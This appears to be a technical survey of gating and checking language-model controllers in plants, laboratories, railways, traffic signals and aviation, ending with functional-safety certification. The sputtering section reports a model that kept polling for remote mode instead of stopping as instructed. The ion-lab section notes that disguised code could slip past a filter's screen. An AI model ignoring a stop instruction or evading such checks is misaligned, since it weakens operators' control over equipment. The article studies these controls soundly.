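In a simulation from December 2025, a language model on a desktop computer kept an oven at 150 °C, plus or minus 10, using the smallest useful set of commands, 1 for heater on and 0 for heater off. At each step, the prompt gave the temperature and the previous command. The prompt also included a plain-English instruction to heat at 140 °C or below, stop at 160 °C or above, and otherwise repeat the previous command. The software limited each answer to one token, took the most likely one, and rejected anything except 0 or 1. If a few retries had also failed,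 a conventional coded relay with the same two thresholds would have supplied the command.

The model's commands matched the coded relay's throughout the validation run, and both switched the heater 20 times. Adding random errors to the temperature readings raised the model's count only to 21. Without the instruction to repeat the last command, the count rose to 58, which would wear out a real switch much sooner.

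The restriction did nothing to keep the oven at a safe temperature, because it permitted both answers at every temperature. If the model had answered 1 at 165 °C, the software would have accepted it and the oven would have kept heating. State-dependent rules could forbid 1 at 160 °C and above and 0 at 140 °C and below, but those two rules would reproduce most of the relay's logic, and the model would have a choice only when the temperature was between 140 and 160 °C.

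The fallback never ran because the model gave no invalid answers, and a valid wrong answer would not have triggered it. A plant that has the coded relay as a fallback already has a controller that can do the whole job. The language model adds a way for an operator to change the thresholds by editing a sentence. The researchers limit the method to slow processes because the model's response time varies.

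### Simulating, checking and asking again

On the Imperial College rig, the model had a wider choice because it set a power for each of two heaters. One check was whether the proposal would bring the average temperature closer to the setpoint, and another was whether the powers were physically possible, for example between 0 and 0.3 watts.

During the physical trial, the temperature check led to 39 revisions and the power check to 20. Constrained decoding could have enforced the power check's range without any retries. Vyas and Mercangöz compared the results with those of a PID controller, the standard industrial method, which calculates a correction from the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

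| Controller | Average error on the physical rig (degrees) | Average error on the simulated copy (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Not tested | 2.12 |

The paper describes the model's performance as similar to PID's. That is reasonable for the physical rig, where the model's error was about a third larger than PID's, but generous for the simulated copy, where it was three times PID's.

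The models also predicted temperatures poorly. In one example, a heater warmed by about half a degree between seconds 3 and 30, but the model predicted a rise of 3.7 degrees. Some of its calculations ignored heat loss, and others treated the whole period as a single step. A check that relies on such a prediction can reject a good setting or approve a bad one, which is a reason to have ordinary software do the calculation.

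The general design hands control to a conservative fallback or a person when the retries run out. In the heater trial, however, the software applied the best action it had after a fixed number of attempts. A failed check could therefore delay a command but not permanently block it.

The route-finding test in the same work measured the benefit of checking more directly. On the largest diagrams, with 25 plant states and 300 permitted transitions, GPT-4o found a valid route in 80% of cases at the first attempt and in 100% after up to five retries. GPT-4o mini improved from 85% to 100%, but a small Llama model improved only from 25% to 30%. Feedback from a gate is useful only if the model can act on it, and the Llama model often proposed routes it had already tried, even though the prompt told it not to. The test is evidence about retries, but it does not justify using a language model for this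 task, because an ordinary search algorithm would have found the shortest route every time.

*Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) applies a similar approach to a mixing module from a process plant. A digital twin supplies engineering knowledge for the prompts and simulates each corrective action before the plant carries it out.

### A checker that reads plant diagrams

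*Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) describes a design that gives the model less authority. The model observes the plant and proposes actions, and conventional software with fixed rules verifies and executes them.

The verification uses the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing that shows the vessels, pipes, valves and sensors and gives each device a tag. The software treats the drawing as a network and checks four things:

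- whether the device in the proposal exists
- whether a command can operate it
- whether the proposal is consistent with the position the device takes when it fails
- what the action would affect downstream

The software also compares the proposal with a list of forbidden actions for the scenario. On the heated tank, it would reject a command to open a valve that isn't in the drawing, or to change the setting of a level gauge, which can only be read.

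Schall tested the design in five synthetic scenarios. Three came from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control researchers have used as a benchmark since 1993. The other two involved a reactor and a dryer. Across 50 runs, the model proposed unsafe actions in 10 to 70% of runs, depending on the scenario. The checker caught every invalid proposal in the categories it covered. It also caught every covered fault in a separate set of 43 proposals that Schall wrote to test it.

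"Covered" means that a proposal either failed one of the checks on the diagram or appeared on the list of forbidden actions. This excludes many mistakes, such as opening the right valve too late or running the right heater at twice the necessary power. If nobody had listed "open the outlet while the heater is on", that command could pass too, since the outlet exists, can be opened and leads where the drawing shows. Checks on the diagram also can't detect a stuck sensor, even if the diagram is correct.

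The result still shows more about the value of a restriction than the oven trial, because the model often proposed actions that the checker had to stop. But as with Rafy's grid gate, a perfect score on a list of forbidden actions mainly confirms that the software applies the list correctly. The score also counts only missed faults, so plant operators would still need to know how many good proposals the checker rejects.

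### Programs for a trapped-ion experiment

The systems described so far all start from a known set of devices or commands. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead let Claude Opus 4.8 write its own programs for a real physics experiment at Duke University. The apparatus uses electric fields to hold a calcium ion and a molecular ion in a vacuum, and lasers to cool and control them. ARTIQ is the software that operates it.

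Nobody could list every permitted program in advance, so the restriction applies to what each program would make the hardware do. A filter between the model and the equipment works in four steps:

1. It screens the program for forbidden constructs, such as an instruction to run other software on the host computer.
2. It runs the program in a simulator, which records every frequency, voltage and pulse that the program would send.
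3. It compares each operation with the limits that an operator has set for that device.
4. If all of them are within limits, it issues an authorisation token for that exact call. This token is a digital permit, not a unit of text, and works only once.

The filter blocks a call if any operation in it exceeds its limit. It sends the call to a person if a device has no configured limits or if the operation is sensitive, such as switching off the field that holds the ions. It always rejects programs that operate the oxygen gas valve. The model has no connection to the oven that supplies atoms to the trap, which is the strongest restriction in the system and needs no checking.

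The model built a calibration procedure in five stages and needed the operator's advice in only one. In that stage, its first cooling sequence took about 80 milliseconds. When the operator asked for a faster one, the model changed the method and reduced the time to 19 milliseconds with similar results.

The model had more trouble with magnetic noise from the mains supply. It measured the noise and sent an opposing signal to a coil, which extended the usable life of the ion's quantum state nearly tenfold, to about 1.5 milliseconds. But it repeatedly kept adjusting two settings after this had stopped helping, and the operator had to suggest a different approach. The filter didn't prevent this because it doesn't check whether an experiment makes sense.

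In a test on control hardware at a second laboratory, the filter approved all 631 realistic calibration programs. This was an easier test than Xia's requests close to the voltage limit, since ordinary calibrations presumably stay well within their limits. The filter also blocked intended actions that exceeded a configured limit. However, deliberately disguised code could get past the first screen, so the researchers recommend replacing that screen's list of forbidden constructs with a list of permitted ones.

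Two weaknesses would matter more in a plant. The simulator follows only one path through a program because it gives each measurement a fixed result, such as zero for the light detector. One path was enough for the calibration programs, whose operations were fixed before any measurement, but plant control nearly always depends on measurements. Suppose a program for the tank sets the heater to 0 if the level is below 40% and to 100 otherwise. If the simulated level gauge always returned zero, the simulator would never reach the command that sets the heater to 100. Wang and colleagues' filter rejects programs that depend on measurements when it detects them, but this would exclude most feedback control.

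The second weakness is that stored approvals can become outdated. To save time, the filter does not simulate a program again if an identical one has already passed. If an operator later tightens a limit, the old approval stays valid until somebody deletes it by hand. A plant that fitted a larger outlet valve would have the same problem with its approved procedures.

The trial did not measure how often the filter prevented damage in ordinary work. Wang and colleagues plan a long unattended run, whose incident log should provide better evidence.

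### Mirrors that passed every check

Magnetron sputtering builds thin layers by knocking atoms off a target, which then settle on a surface. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write recipes for a real sputtering machine. Each mirror needed 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. The researchers decided in advance to count an error of up to 3% as a success.

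The model had access to 17 tools, divided into three levels. The lowest level was for reading the machine's state, the middle one for uploading and starting recipes, and the highest for commanding devices directly. The model's key covered only the lower two levels. The control software checked the key again on every call, and the model's commands had to pass the same interlocks as commands from the operator's panel. A PLC ran the vacuum and gas systems separately.

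| Deposition | Basis for the layer times | Thickness per pair | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Laboratory records | 8.254 nm | 20.5% |
| Second | Same recipe | 8.191 nm | 19.6% |
| Third | Model's first correction | 6.695 nm | 2.26% |
| Fourth | Model's second correction | 6.796 nm | 0.79% |

The first two mirrors failed because the records were out of date. They listed carbon's growth rate as 0.0403 nanometres a second, but the actual rate was about 0.053, so in 133 seconds the machine deposited 7.0 nanometres of carbon instead of 5.4. The recipe had passed validation without a warning. Its commands were all permitted and did not harm the machine, but they produced mirrors with too much carbon.

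The researchers corrected the error by fitting X-ray measurements and giving the results to the model, which calculated new layer times. The model could not change the measurements, because it could read and write only its own project in the laboratory notebook. This restriction makes the reported improvement more credible, though it did not make the machine safer.

Penkov and colleagues list two other events that the safety layer did not prevent. The machine once ran a complete recipe with nothing in the sample holder, because no sensor checked for a sample. A thickness check revealed the mistake the same day. In the other event, X-ray measurements revealed that the base layer of ruthenium was about a third too thin. The model had used a growth rate measured on much thinner layers, and it kept the same deposition time after measurements had shown the problem.

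The trial also exposed problems in the software between the model and the machine. The control software returned a success message as soon as it accepted a command, before the machine had acted. If an interlock then blocked the action, only the event log showed it. In one case, the software accepted a badly formed command to a power supply and silently discarded it, so the supply stayed off while the caller treated it as on. If the connection failed, the model had no way to check whether its last command had run, and sending it again might run it twice. After an order to abort, the machine took around 30 seconds to shut down.

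These faults would affect a tank in the same way. A gate's log can prove that the gate released HEATER 0, but not that the heater is off. The software should read the heater's state after each command, preferably from a current sensor rather than a stored value. On one failed run, a stale power-supply reading in the sputtering software hid the fact that the machine had produced no plasma.

Once, the control software rejected three recipe uploads because the machine was in local mode, which allows control only from the machine itself. Instead of stopping as instructed, the model kept checking whether remote mode had returned. The mode setting still kept the recipes off the machine, and nothing dangerous happened.

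The evidence comes from one machine and four scored mirrors. The researchers had planned to compare the model's recipe with one that a person wrote in the same language, but they never made the second mirror needed for the comparison. Nobody deliberately tried to break the safety layer. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, as the paper discloses. The paper also reports 16 defects from the trial, including faults in that software.

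### Cooling, heating and offices

Restricted machine-learning control of buildings is older than the language-model trials. In 2018, Google described a system, not based on a language model, that directly controlled the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, it predicted how different actions would affect energy use and chose the best one within a set of safety limits. The local control system checked the choice again before carrying it out, and operators could take back control at any time. Google reported energy savings of around 30% and acknowledged that the system could have saved more with a wider operating range.

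Language models have much less of a record in buildings. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of heating, ventilation and air conditioning, published from 2023 to March 2026. None reported sustained operation in a building. Four reached the pilot stage, and two of those described the same project. Of the 15 papers on control, 12 used only simulations.

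One trial took place in a real office and ran for about seven and a half weeks over two periods. A language model chose heating and cooling setpoints using sensor readings, heat maps of the room and comments from the occupants. The reported energy saving was 47.9% in the condition that used the language model alone.

This is a large saving, but the trial covered one office and was too short to include a full heating season and a full cooling season. It also provides little evidence about the value of restricting commands. Neubauer and colleagues note that control prototypes of this type have no formal layer of constraints between the model's output and the equipment. An office was a reasonable place to start, because a bad setpoint there usually causes discomfort and the occupants can complain. The same model connected to a chemical reactor would need much stronger protection.

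The survey rates none of the 66 systems ready for use now, three ready for trials in the near term and 63 suitable only for research. The office project accounts for two of the three. The third extracts information from building documents and doesn't control any equipment. For now, the survey recommends language models for work such as cleaning up sensor names, searching manuals and explaining a conventional controller's decisions. It may miss recent systems, because peer review is slow, and systems that companies have installed but not published. Still, the published research on buildings contains no field evidence that a language model can control equipment safely over the long term.

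### Working process plants

A greenhouse is more like a process plant than an office is, because its controller has to balance several conditions at once. *Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) compared three versions of a model on a physical greenhouse testbed: one with only a prompt, one that could query past data, and one that could use predictions. The prompt alone gave workable control. The versions with tools adapted better when the goals changed but could be more sensitive to constraints, so giving a model more information does not necessarily make it easier to restrict.

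*Hybrid AI and LLM-Enabled Agent-Based Real-Time Decision Support Architecture* (2025) describes a system for food or drinks plants in which a language model issues no commands. The system supports clean-in-place, the automatic washing of tanks and pipes without taking them apart. Conventional rules calculate the state of the process and raise alarms, and the language model answers operators' questions about the data. The existing cleaning controls stayed the same. In audited samples, the median error in the model's numerical answers was below 3%.

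The sanitising stages met their specifications in every run the researchers evaluated, but not because of the language model, which controlled none of them. A wrong answer from the model could still lead an operator to make a bad decision. Limiting the model to a permitted set of commands would not prevent this, because the operator would issue the command.

Experience with models that issue commands in working plants is harder to find. The programme for the IFAC World Congress' August 2026 *Pre-Congress Workshop* on language-model agents in process engineering still lists safety validation among the problems that engineers must address before industrial deployment.

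## Trains, road traffic and aircraft

Railways have used state-dependent permission since the nineteenth century. A dispatcher requests a route for a train, and a separate system called the interlocking allows or refuses it. Early interlockings were frames of levers that physically blocked one another. Modern ones apply the same kind of rule using relays or safety computers.

### One request for a route

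Suppose a train is approaching a small station from the west, and signal 1 is red. Beyond the signal, a set of points (movable rails that send a train one way or the other) leads to platform 1 or platform 2. When the dispatcher requests the route from signal 1 to platform 2, the interlocking goes through four steps:

1. It checks that no conflicting route is in force, such as one that brings another train into platform 2 from the east.
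2. It checks that every section of track on the route is clear, using electrical circuits in the rails or devices that count axles in and out.
3. It moves the points toward platform 2, waits for detectors to confirm their position, and locks them.
4. It turns signal 1 green.

For a route $r$, let $P_r$ be its points, $T_r$ its track sections and $X_r$ the routes that conflict with it. The condition for a green signal is then

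$$c_r(x) = \bigwedge_{p \in P_r} \text{locked}(p)\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{s \in T_r} \text{clear}(s)\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{q \in X_r} \neg\,\text{set}(q)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". This is the same kind of condition as the 40% rule on the heated tank, but the interlocking keeps evaluating it after it has granted the request. If the points lose their detection, the signal goes back to red. And if the dispatcher cancels the route in front of an approaching train, the points stay locked until the train has stopped or a timer has run out, because otherwise they could move underneath it.

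### A language model as the dispatcher

Suppose a language model replaces the dispatcher. Its permitted set has a command to set each route, a command to cancel each route, HOLD and CALL OPERATOR. If the model sends the command for a route into platform 2 while another train is standing there, the interlocking rejects the command and signal 1 stays red. The same happens if the platform was free when the model started to answer but a train arrived 30 seconds later. If the model stops answering, trains wait at red signals. The interlocking therefore prevents collisions and derailments on moving points whatever the model commands, as long as the equipment works and drivers or automatic brakes stop trains at red signals.

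The interlocking does much less to control the order of trains. For example, an 80 km/h freight train and a 160 km/h express may both need to enter a 40-kilometre stretch with nowhere to overtake. If the model sends the freight train first, the express takes at least 30 minutes instead of 15. Every command is safe, so the interlocking accepts them all.

A worse sequence can stop the line completely. Two stations, West and East, have two platforms each and a single track between them. The model fills both platforms at West with eastbound trains and both platforms at East with westbound ones. No train can then leave, because the other station has no free platform. Ramadge and Wonham wanted supervisors to avoid this kind of blocking, but the interlocking permits each step toward it. A rule that always keeps one of the four platforms free would prevent this particular deadlock, but it belongs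 in the traffic-management software, where a delay in checking it harms nobody.

Some routes are also wrong for a particular train. An interlocking often has no information about the type of train, so it may let an electric train onto a track without overhead wires, or a long train into a short platform.

### Commands that bypass the interlocking

The interlocking's protection is weakest when equipment fails, because staff then need ways around it. If an axle counter miscounts, an empty section appears occupied and every route through it is blocked. Staff can reset the counter after confirming that the section is empty. A model with access to the reset command could declare a section clear while a train was standing in it. The interlocking would still apply its rule correctly, but because the section was wrongly recorded as clear, it could allow another train in.

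Dispatchers can also authorise a driver by radio to pass a red signal at low speed, and that instruction doesn't go through the interlocking. If the same model sets routes and writes messages to drivers, a whitelist of route commands doesn't restrict the messages, so the permitted set has to cover them too. The simplest rule is to leave both of these commands to people.

Bad data can weaken the protection even when nobody issues an unusual command. On the European Train Control System (ETCS), trackside equipment tells trains how far and how fast they may go. Lecomte and Germain (2026) report in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* that in 2019 a French high-speed train running under ETCS went through a set of points at 165 km/h where the limit was 100. The national accident investigators recommended that assessments of ETCS data validation explicitly use verification, testing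 and formal proof.

Lecomte and Germain work at CLEARSY, a French company that sells software for such proofs. They had Claude draft checking rules from the ETCS specifications, while a solver and human reviewers decided which to keep. In a test on data with deliberate errors, 28 of 42 rules passed and 7 failed, and each failure matched a planted error. The other 7 rules had nothing to check, a result the solver reports separately so that nobody mistakes it for a pass.

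The track data is enough to check only 43 of the 147 rules that they extracted from the specifications, and they had written 22 of those. Their one documented example of the toolchain stopping the model is modest. A simulator refused to load a scenario that Claude had written, apparently because it lacked a checksum. The design is sensible for preparing data, since an engineer can wait for the solver and nothing moves in the meantime, but the results of the human review are still to come.

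### Checkers for cameras on trains

A driverless train without signals in the cab has to recognise the signals beside the track. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues tested two safeguards for a neural network that recognises these signals in camera images (*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, 2024). The network is not a language model, but the safeguards act on its output as a gate would.

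One safeguard is a shield that has a map of the signals. It ignores detections where the map shows no signal, and stops the train if the network detects nothing where the map shows one. The researchers wrote the shield in the B method, a mathematical language for specifying software and proving its properties, which railways have used for more than 25 years. The other safeguard is a certificate checker, conventional image-processing software that looks for the expected features in the part of the image the network has marked. It rejects the detection if it doesn't find them.

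They ran 500 simulated trips through a shunting yard for each combination.

| Protection | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (simulator units) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 6.4 |
| Checker only | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Shield only | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Shield and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 |
| Shield, with a checker that can't reject stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 |

The perfect score without protection is misleading, because the network falsely detected so many stop signals that the train halted almost immediately and never reached a real one.

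Adding the checker to the shield made the train more dangerous. The checker removed every false detection, but it also rejected many correct ones, including real stop signals. The shield didn't compensate when the network had already recognised a signal as permitting movement and the signal then changed to stop. In that case the shield no longer applied, so a missed or rejected detection let the train run past the signal. When the researchers prevented the checker from rejecting stop signals, the train was about as safe as with the shield alone. A train should treat a doubtful stop signal as a stop signal, so a checker should not be able to remove one.

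Signals changed at random far more often than in a real yard, and the images came from a small set of videos, so these percentages don't estimate accident rates. But even 82.8% is much too low for a railway, and Gruteser and colleagues say the error rates must fall before certification.

### A path that is easier to check than to find

*Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) describes a checker for a different task, deciding how far the track ahead is free. A neural network proposes a path along the rails, and a controller written using the B method checks it. CLEARSY says in *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) that it ran the study for the International Union of Railways.

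The slides by Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, describe a network that reads an image from one camera and marks two lines where it finds rails. The controller looks for rail edges along those lines in the image from a second camera. It then tests whether the lines could be real rails, which run parallel, 1,435 millimetres apart, with limited slopes and curves. If they pass, it calculates the distance to the end of the path. Otherwise, it reports a free distance of zero. The reported distance must never exceed the true one, so that the train can stop before the first obstacle.

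The network was correct about 90% of the time after training on 650 images from a train game. In this design, a mistake should cause only unnecessary braking, because the safety argument doesn't rely on any assumption about the network. The controller can be simple because it never has to search for the track. Henon concludes that the method suits problems whose answers are easier to verify than to find.

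The argument assumes that only a free track looks like two parallel lines at that spacing. A small object between the rails might leave both visible, and the controller would then measure a free distance that extends past the object. Henon presents the work as a proof of concept and says a real system would combine several kinds of sensor. A dispatcher's plan has a similar structure. Working out a good order for twenty trains is hard, but software can quickly check a proposed order for deadlocks.

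*Low Cost High Integrity Platform* (Lecomte, 2020) describes a railway safety computer from CLEARSY that switches off its outputs when it detects a fault in itself. This is safe if the equipment it controls stops when it receives no signal, as railway equipment usually does.

### Advice to a driver

A language model can also help on a train without being connected to the controls. *A Driver Advisory System Based on Large Language Model for High-Speed Train* (Luo, Xun and colleagues, 2025) starts from a real incident in China. A train lost traction while accelerating toward a neutral section, a short stretch of line without power that trains have to coast through. The driver couldn't reach the onboard mechanic in time, and the train stopped in the neutral section.

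The system answers a train driver's questions about faults. The researchers trained ChatGLM3-6B, a small Chinese model, on about 10,100 questions and answers on railway law, regulations and equipment. For each question, the software also finds the five most similar passages in the manuals, and the model uses them to revise its answer. On 300 questions from a driver examination, the training improved answer accuracy by an average of 10%, and the search raised recall (how much of the reference answer the model reproduced) by about 4%. The researchers then worked through two types of fault in simulation.

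A current model would probably know more than ChatGLM3 did. The trial doesn't measure whether drivers handle faults faster or better with the system, and examination questions are a poor test of how well it would help a driver who has half a minute before a neutral section. The driver has to check the system's advice, which works only if the driver can recognise a wrong answer. The interlocking and the train's automatic brakes still limit the harm from bad advice.

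### Choosing a phase at a road junction

Traffic signals suit a short command list. A phase is a group of movements that get green together, and *ProcessLight* (2026), a method for training language models to control signals, lets the model choose from four phases at a junction. One phase, for example, releases the straight-on traffic from east and west. No phase contains conflicting movements, so the model can't turn two crossing streams green together, whichever phase it chooses. The prompt also names the phase with the highest computed pressure, a measure based on queues, and a conventional program could choose that phase without a language model.

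The timing rules depend on the state. *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (2026), which does not appear to use a language model, writes the permitted set at time $t$ as

$$A_t = \begin{cases} \{q_t\} & \text{if } \tau_t < g_{\min} \\ A & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $q_t$ is the phase that is green now, $\tau_t$ how long it has been green and $g_{\min}$ the minimum green time. Until the minimum has passed, the only permitted choice is to keep the current phase. The signal software inserts the yellow interval itself. In *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Optimization for Emergency-Priority Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a single supervisor enforces the minimum green and a short all-red period on every controller, from a fixed timetable to a quantum optimiser.

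*When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models that choose one option from a list and give a probability for each option, instead of writing text. The models were TypeSafe's Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. In simulation, they chose traffic-light phases every 5 seconds at two single junctions, a grid of four junctions and a network of three. A wrapper kept each green between 5 and 50 seconds and enforced 2 seconds of yellow.

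The comparison included a fixed timetable, a rule that serves the longest queues, the established MaxPressure method, a controller trained by trial and error, and four chat models. The two models that chose among options were competitive with established controllers in several scenarios but did worse in harder networks. The scores were waiting time and the number of vehicles served, so they measure how well the models chose among safe phases. Nearly all the controllers used the same wrapper, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without it.

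Delay could have been a problem on real roads. In a separate test of the same models on travel choices, a typical call took about 0.4 seconds for Jev, 0.7 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions and 1.0 to 1.4 for the chat models. Setting all the junctions in the grid took four calls in a row. At those speeds, three of the four chat models would need more than 5 seconds, though software could make the calls in parallel.

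In the travel test, Jev's accuracy with one wording of the question ranged from 46% to 63% depending only on the order of the three options. Engineers who give a model a fixed list of phases or commands should test it with the list in different orders.

The wrapper still allows a model to alternate between two busy phases, keep each below 50 seconds, and never serve a side road. It also sets no minimum crossing time for pedestrians. A person walking at 1.2 metres a second needs 10 seconds to cross a 12-metre road, twice the minimum green. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (Shi, 2026) proposes a filter that does protect pedestrian requests. The filter changes an illegal recommendation to the nearest legal one or falls back to a conventional controller. That controller runs the junction by default and consults the language model only in unusual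 traffic. Shi labels the performance figures as illustrative, so the paper provides no evidence that the design works.

### Masking a robot's movements

The permitted phases at a junction follow from a clock and a short list, but checking a robot's movement requires a prediction, because whether "move forward" is safe depends on where the robot will end up. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) extends constrained decoding to moving robots. Its models take camera images and an instruction such as "find a mug", and output one movement at a time from a short list.

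Before each choice, the software predicts where each movement would lead and masks any whose predicted path breaks a rule. The rules are written in signal temporal logic, which is related to linear temporal logic but can also express numerical limits such as distances. For example, a rule can forbid entering certain areas, or returning to an area after leaving it. A softer version lowers the scores of risky movements instead of masking them.

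The results below are averages over three models and three rules, with 200 simulated trips for most combinations.

| Method | Trips that obeyed the rule | Trips that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 77% | 81% |
| Replace a bad movement with a default one | 100% | 71% |
| Mask | 100% | 74% |
| Softer version | 92% | 78% |

Masking unsafe movements did slightly better than replacing them after the model had chosen, because it kept the model's preferences among the safe movements. The 100% compliance holds under the simulator's assumptions. The prediction treats the robot as a simple wheeled vehicle and requires its position to be accurate. When Kapoor and colleagues added random errors of 1 centimetre and 1 degree per step, compliance fell only a little. But those errors were small and random, and if the robot's estimated position were consistently half a metre to the left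 of its real one, the mask would apply the rules for the wrong place.

Road vehicles depend on the same kind of prediction, which must also account for other drivers. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a shield for simulated driving that plans for the worst case in a fixed model of the road. The shield's behaviour was undefined when something happened that was impossible under the model. Late sensor data made it even more cautious. A broader model would cover more situations but forbid more manoeuvres.

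Unlike a car, Kapoor and colleagues' robot can turn on the spot as its default movement, so it can always wait without entering a forbidden area.

### Instructions to aircraft

Air traffic instructions look well suited to constrained decoding because they have a fixed form of call sign, verb and value, such as "Alpha 215, climb flight level 350" (about 35,000 feet). A mask could allow only call signs on the frequency, approved verbs and levels that exist. The pilot then reads the instruction back, and the controller corrects any mistake in the readback.

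These constraints don't keep aircraft apart. Controllers using radar typically keep cruising aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, but an instruction to climb to flight level 350 is correctly formed even if another aircraft is already there. If the model confuses Alpha 215 with Alpha 251, the instruction still passes because both call signs are on the list, and the pilot of the wrong aircraft reads it back correctly. A readback only checks whether the pilot heard the instruction correctly, so it can't catch errors in the instruction itself.

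Separation between aircraft needs a check by software independent of the model. This software takes positions directly from radar or the aircraft's transmissions, projects the new path against the surrounding traffic and rejects any instruction that would break the separation limits. A trial that scored a model only on its phraseology, or let the same model judge the separation, would provide no evidence about safety. Collision-avoidance equipment on board can still order a pilot to climb or descend when a collision is imminent, but it is a last resort, and a controller that routinely relied on it would have no protection left if the equipment failed.

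### How soon each can reach a safe state

The same wrong or missing answer has very different consequences in these systems.

| System | If the model sends nothing | Safe state | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor robot | It stands still | Standing still | About a second |
| Road junction | The signal controller runs a fixed plan | Fixed plan or all red | Seconds |
| Train at 160 km/h | It stops at the next red signal | Stopped | About 90 seconds and 2 kilometres |
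| Cruising aircraft | It continues on its last instruction | Landed | Often half an hour or more |

The figure for the train assumes that it slows by half a metre per second each second. A train needs new permission to keep going, so it eventually stops if none arrives, and the interlocking reserves enough clear track for it to do so. Rejection is therefore a good fallback in most cases, but a train on fire in a tunnel, for example, should usually continue into the open. A road junction can fall back to a fixed plan, though queues will be longer. Its lights can't all stay red for long, because drivers will start to ignore them.

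An aircraft heading for a conflict needs a new instruction to avoid it, so rejecting commands leaves the aircraft on that course. It can fly a holding pattern, like the safe circle that Hobbs and colleagues describe, if it has enough room to reach the pattern and enough fuel to stay in it.

Suppose two aircraft at the same level are 40 nautical miles apart and flying toward each other at 480 knots each. They close at 16 miles a minute, so they will be within 5 miles of each other in about 131 seconds. If one climbs at 1,500 feet a minute, it needs 40 seconds to gain 1,000 feet, and the radio call and the pilot's response may take another 20. The instruction must therefore go out within about 71 seconds, but the slowest decision on the heater rig took 73 seconds. A gate for this task would need to have a tested avoiding instruction ready before it asked the model for a better one, and to send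 the tested one on time if the model was still generating.

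## Can the checker be certified as a safety function?

In the plants and railways described so far, most of the protection came from components outside the language model, such as a PLC, a gate or an interlocking. This suggests that a developer could satisfy a certifier without proving the model safe, by placing a certified checker between the model and the equipment. Whether that works depends on what functional safety standards require of the checker.

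### What IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 require

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on active systems, such as an automatic shutdown (a trip) that cuts power to a heater. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published the general standard, IEC 61508, in 1998 and released the current edition in 2010. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, calls it the manufacturers' standard because companies use it to develop and certify products. Process plant owners and their contractors mostly use IEC 61511, which covers how to combine certified products into a safety system and keep it working. An independent company such as TÜV or Exida usually issues the certificates.

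Both standards start from the hazard. Engineers define the equipment under control, here the heated tank, and ask how the tank and its ordinary controller could cause harm. Suppose a burnt-out heater can start a fatal fire. The ordinary controller lets the water level fall too far once every two years, and the company will accept one such fire in 10,000 years. A safety function has to reduce the risk of fire to that level. It might be specified to cut the heater's power within two seconds when the water level falls to 35%.

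Each occasion on which the function has to act is a demand. The average probability of failure on demand (PFD) can be at most

$$\text{PFD} = \frac{\text{tolerable accidents per year}}{\text{demands per year}} = \frac{0.0001}{0.5} = 0.0002$$

This falls in the band for SIL 3.

| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
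| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

A function is in low-demand mode if demands on it average fewer than one a year, and in high-demand mode if they average one or more. In continuous mode, it operates all the time as part of normal running.

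The bands cover random hardware failures, such as a worn relay, which have a measurable rate, but not systematic faults. If a programmer enters 25% instead of 35%, every copy of the program has the fault from its first day. The standards control such faults with rules for how people work, including traceable requirements, reviews, competent staff and restricted programming languages. These rules get stricter as the SIL rises. For example, ABB's safety manual for one controller allows function block diagrams up to SIL 3 but sequence charts only up to SIL 2.

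A safety function also has to be independent of the controller, so that the two don't fail for the same reason. A clause on industrial furnaces, reproduced in the Czech product-rules database Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, requires the protective system to have sensors independent of process control.

### The argument for certifying only the gate

Under these standards, a model that commands the tank is part of the control system, not the safety system. Plants already run ordinary controllers that have no SIL, protected by safety systems that have one. The argument for certifying only the gate is that the same division can apply to language models.

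Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, recommend a safety case for AI, a written argument with evidence, of the kind a lawyer might make in court. A safety case for the gate would have six premises:

1. Every command to the equipment passes through the gate.
2. The rules cover every hazard that a command can cause.
3. The gate meets the required SIL.
4. Its inputs are independent of the model's.
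5. Rejecting a command leads to a safe state.
6. The rate of unsafe proposals is bounded.

If all six hold, unsafe commands reach the equipment no more often than the company accepts, whatever happens inside the model.

The ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469 (2024) partly supports this approach. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III. Deep learning models usually belong to class II or III. A general-purpose language model seems closest to class III, since nobody can write a full specification of what it should do.

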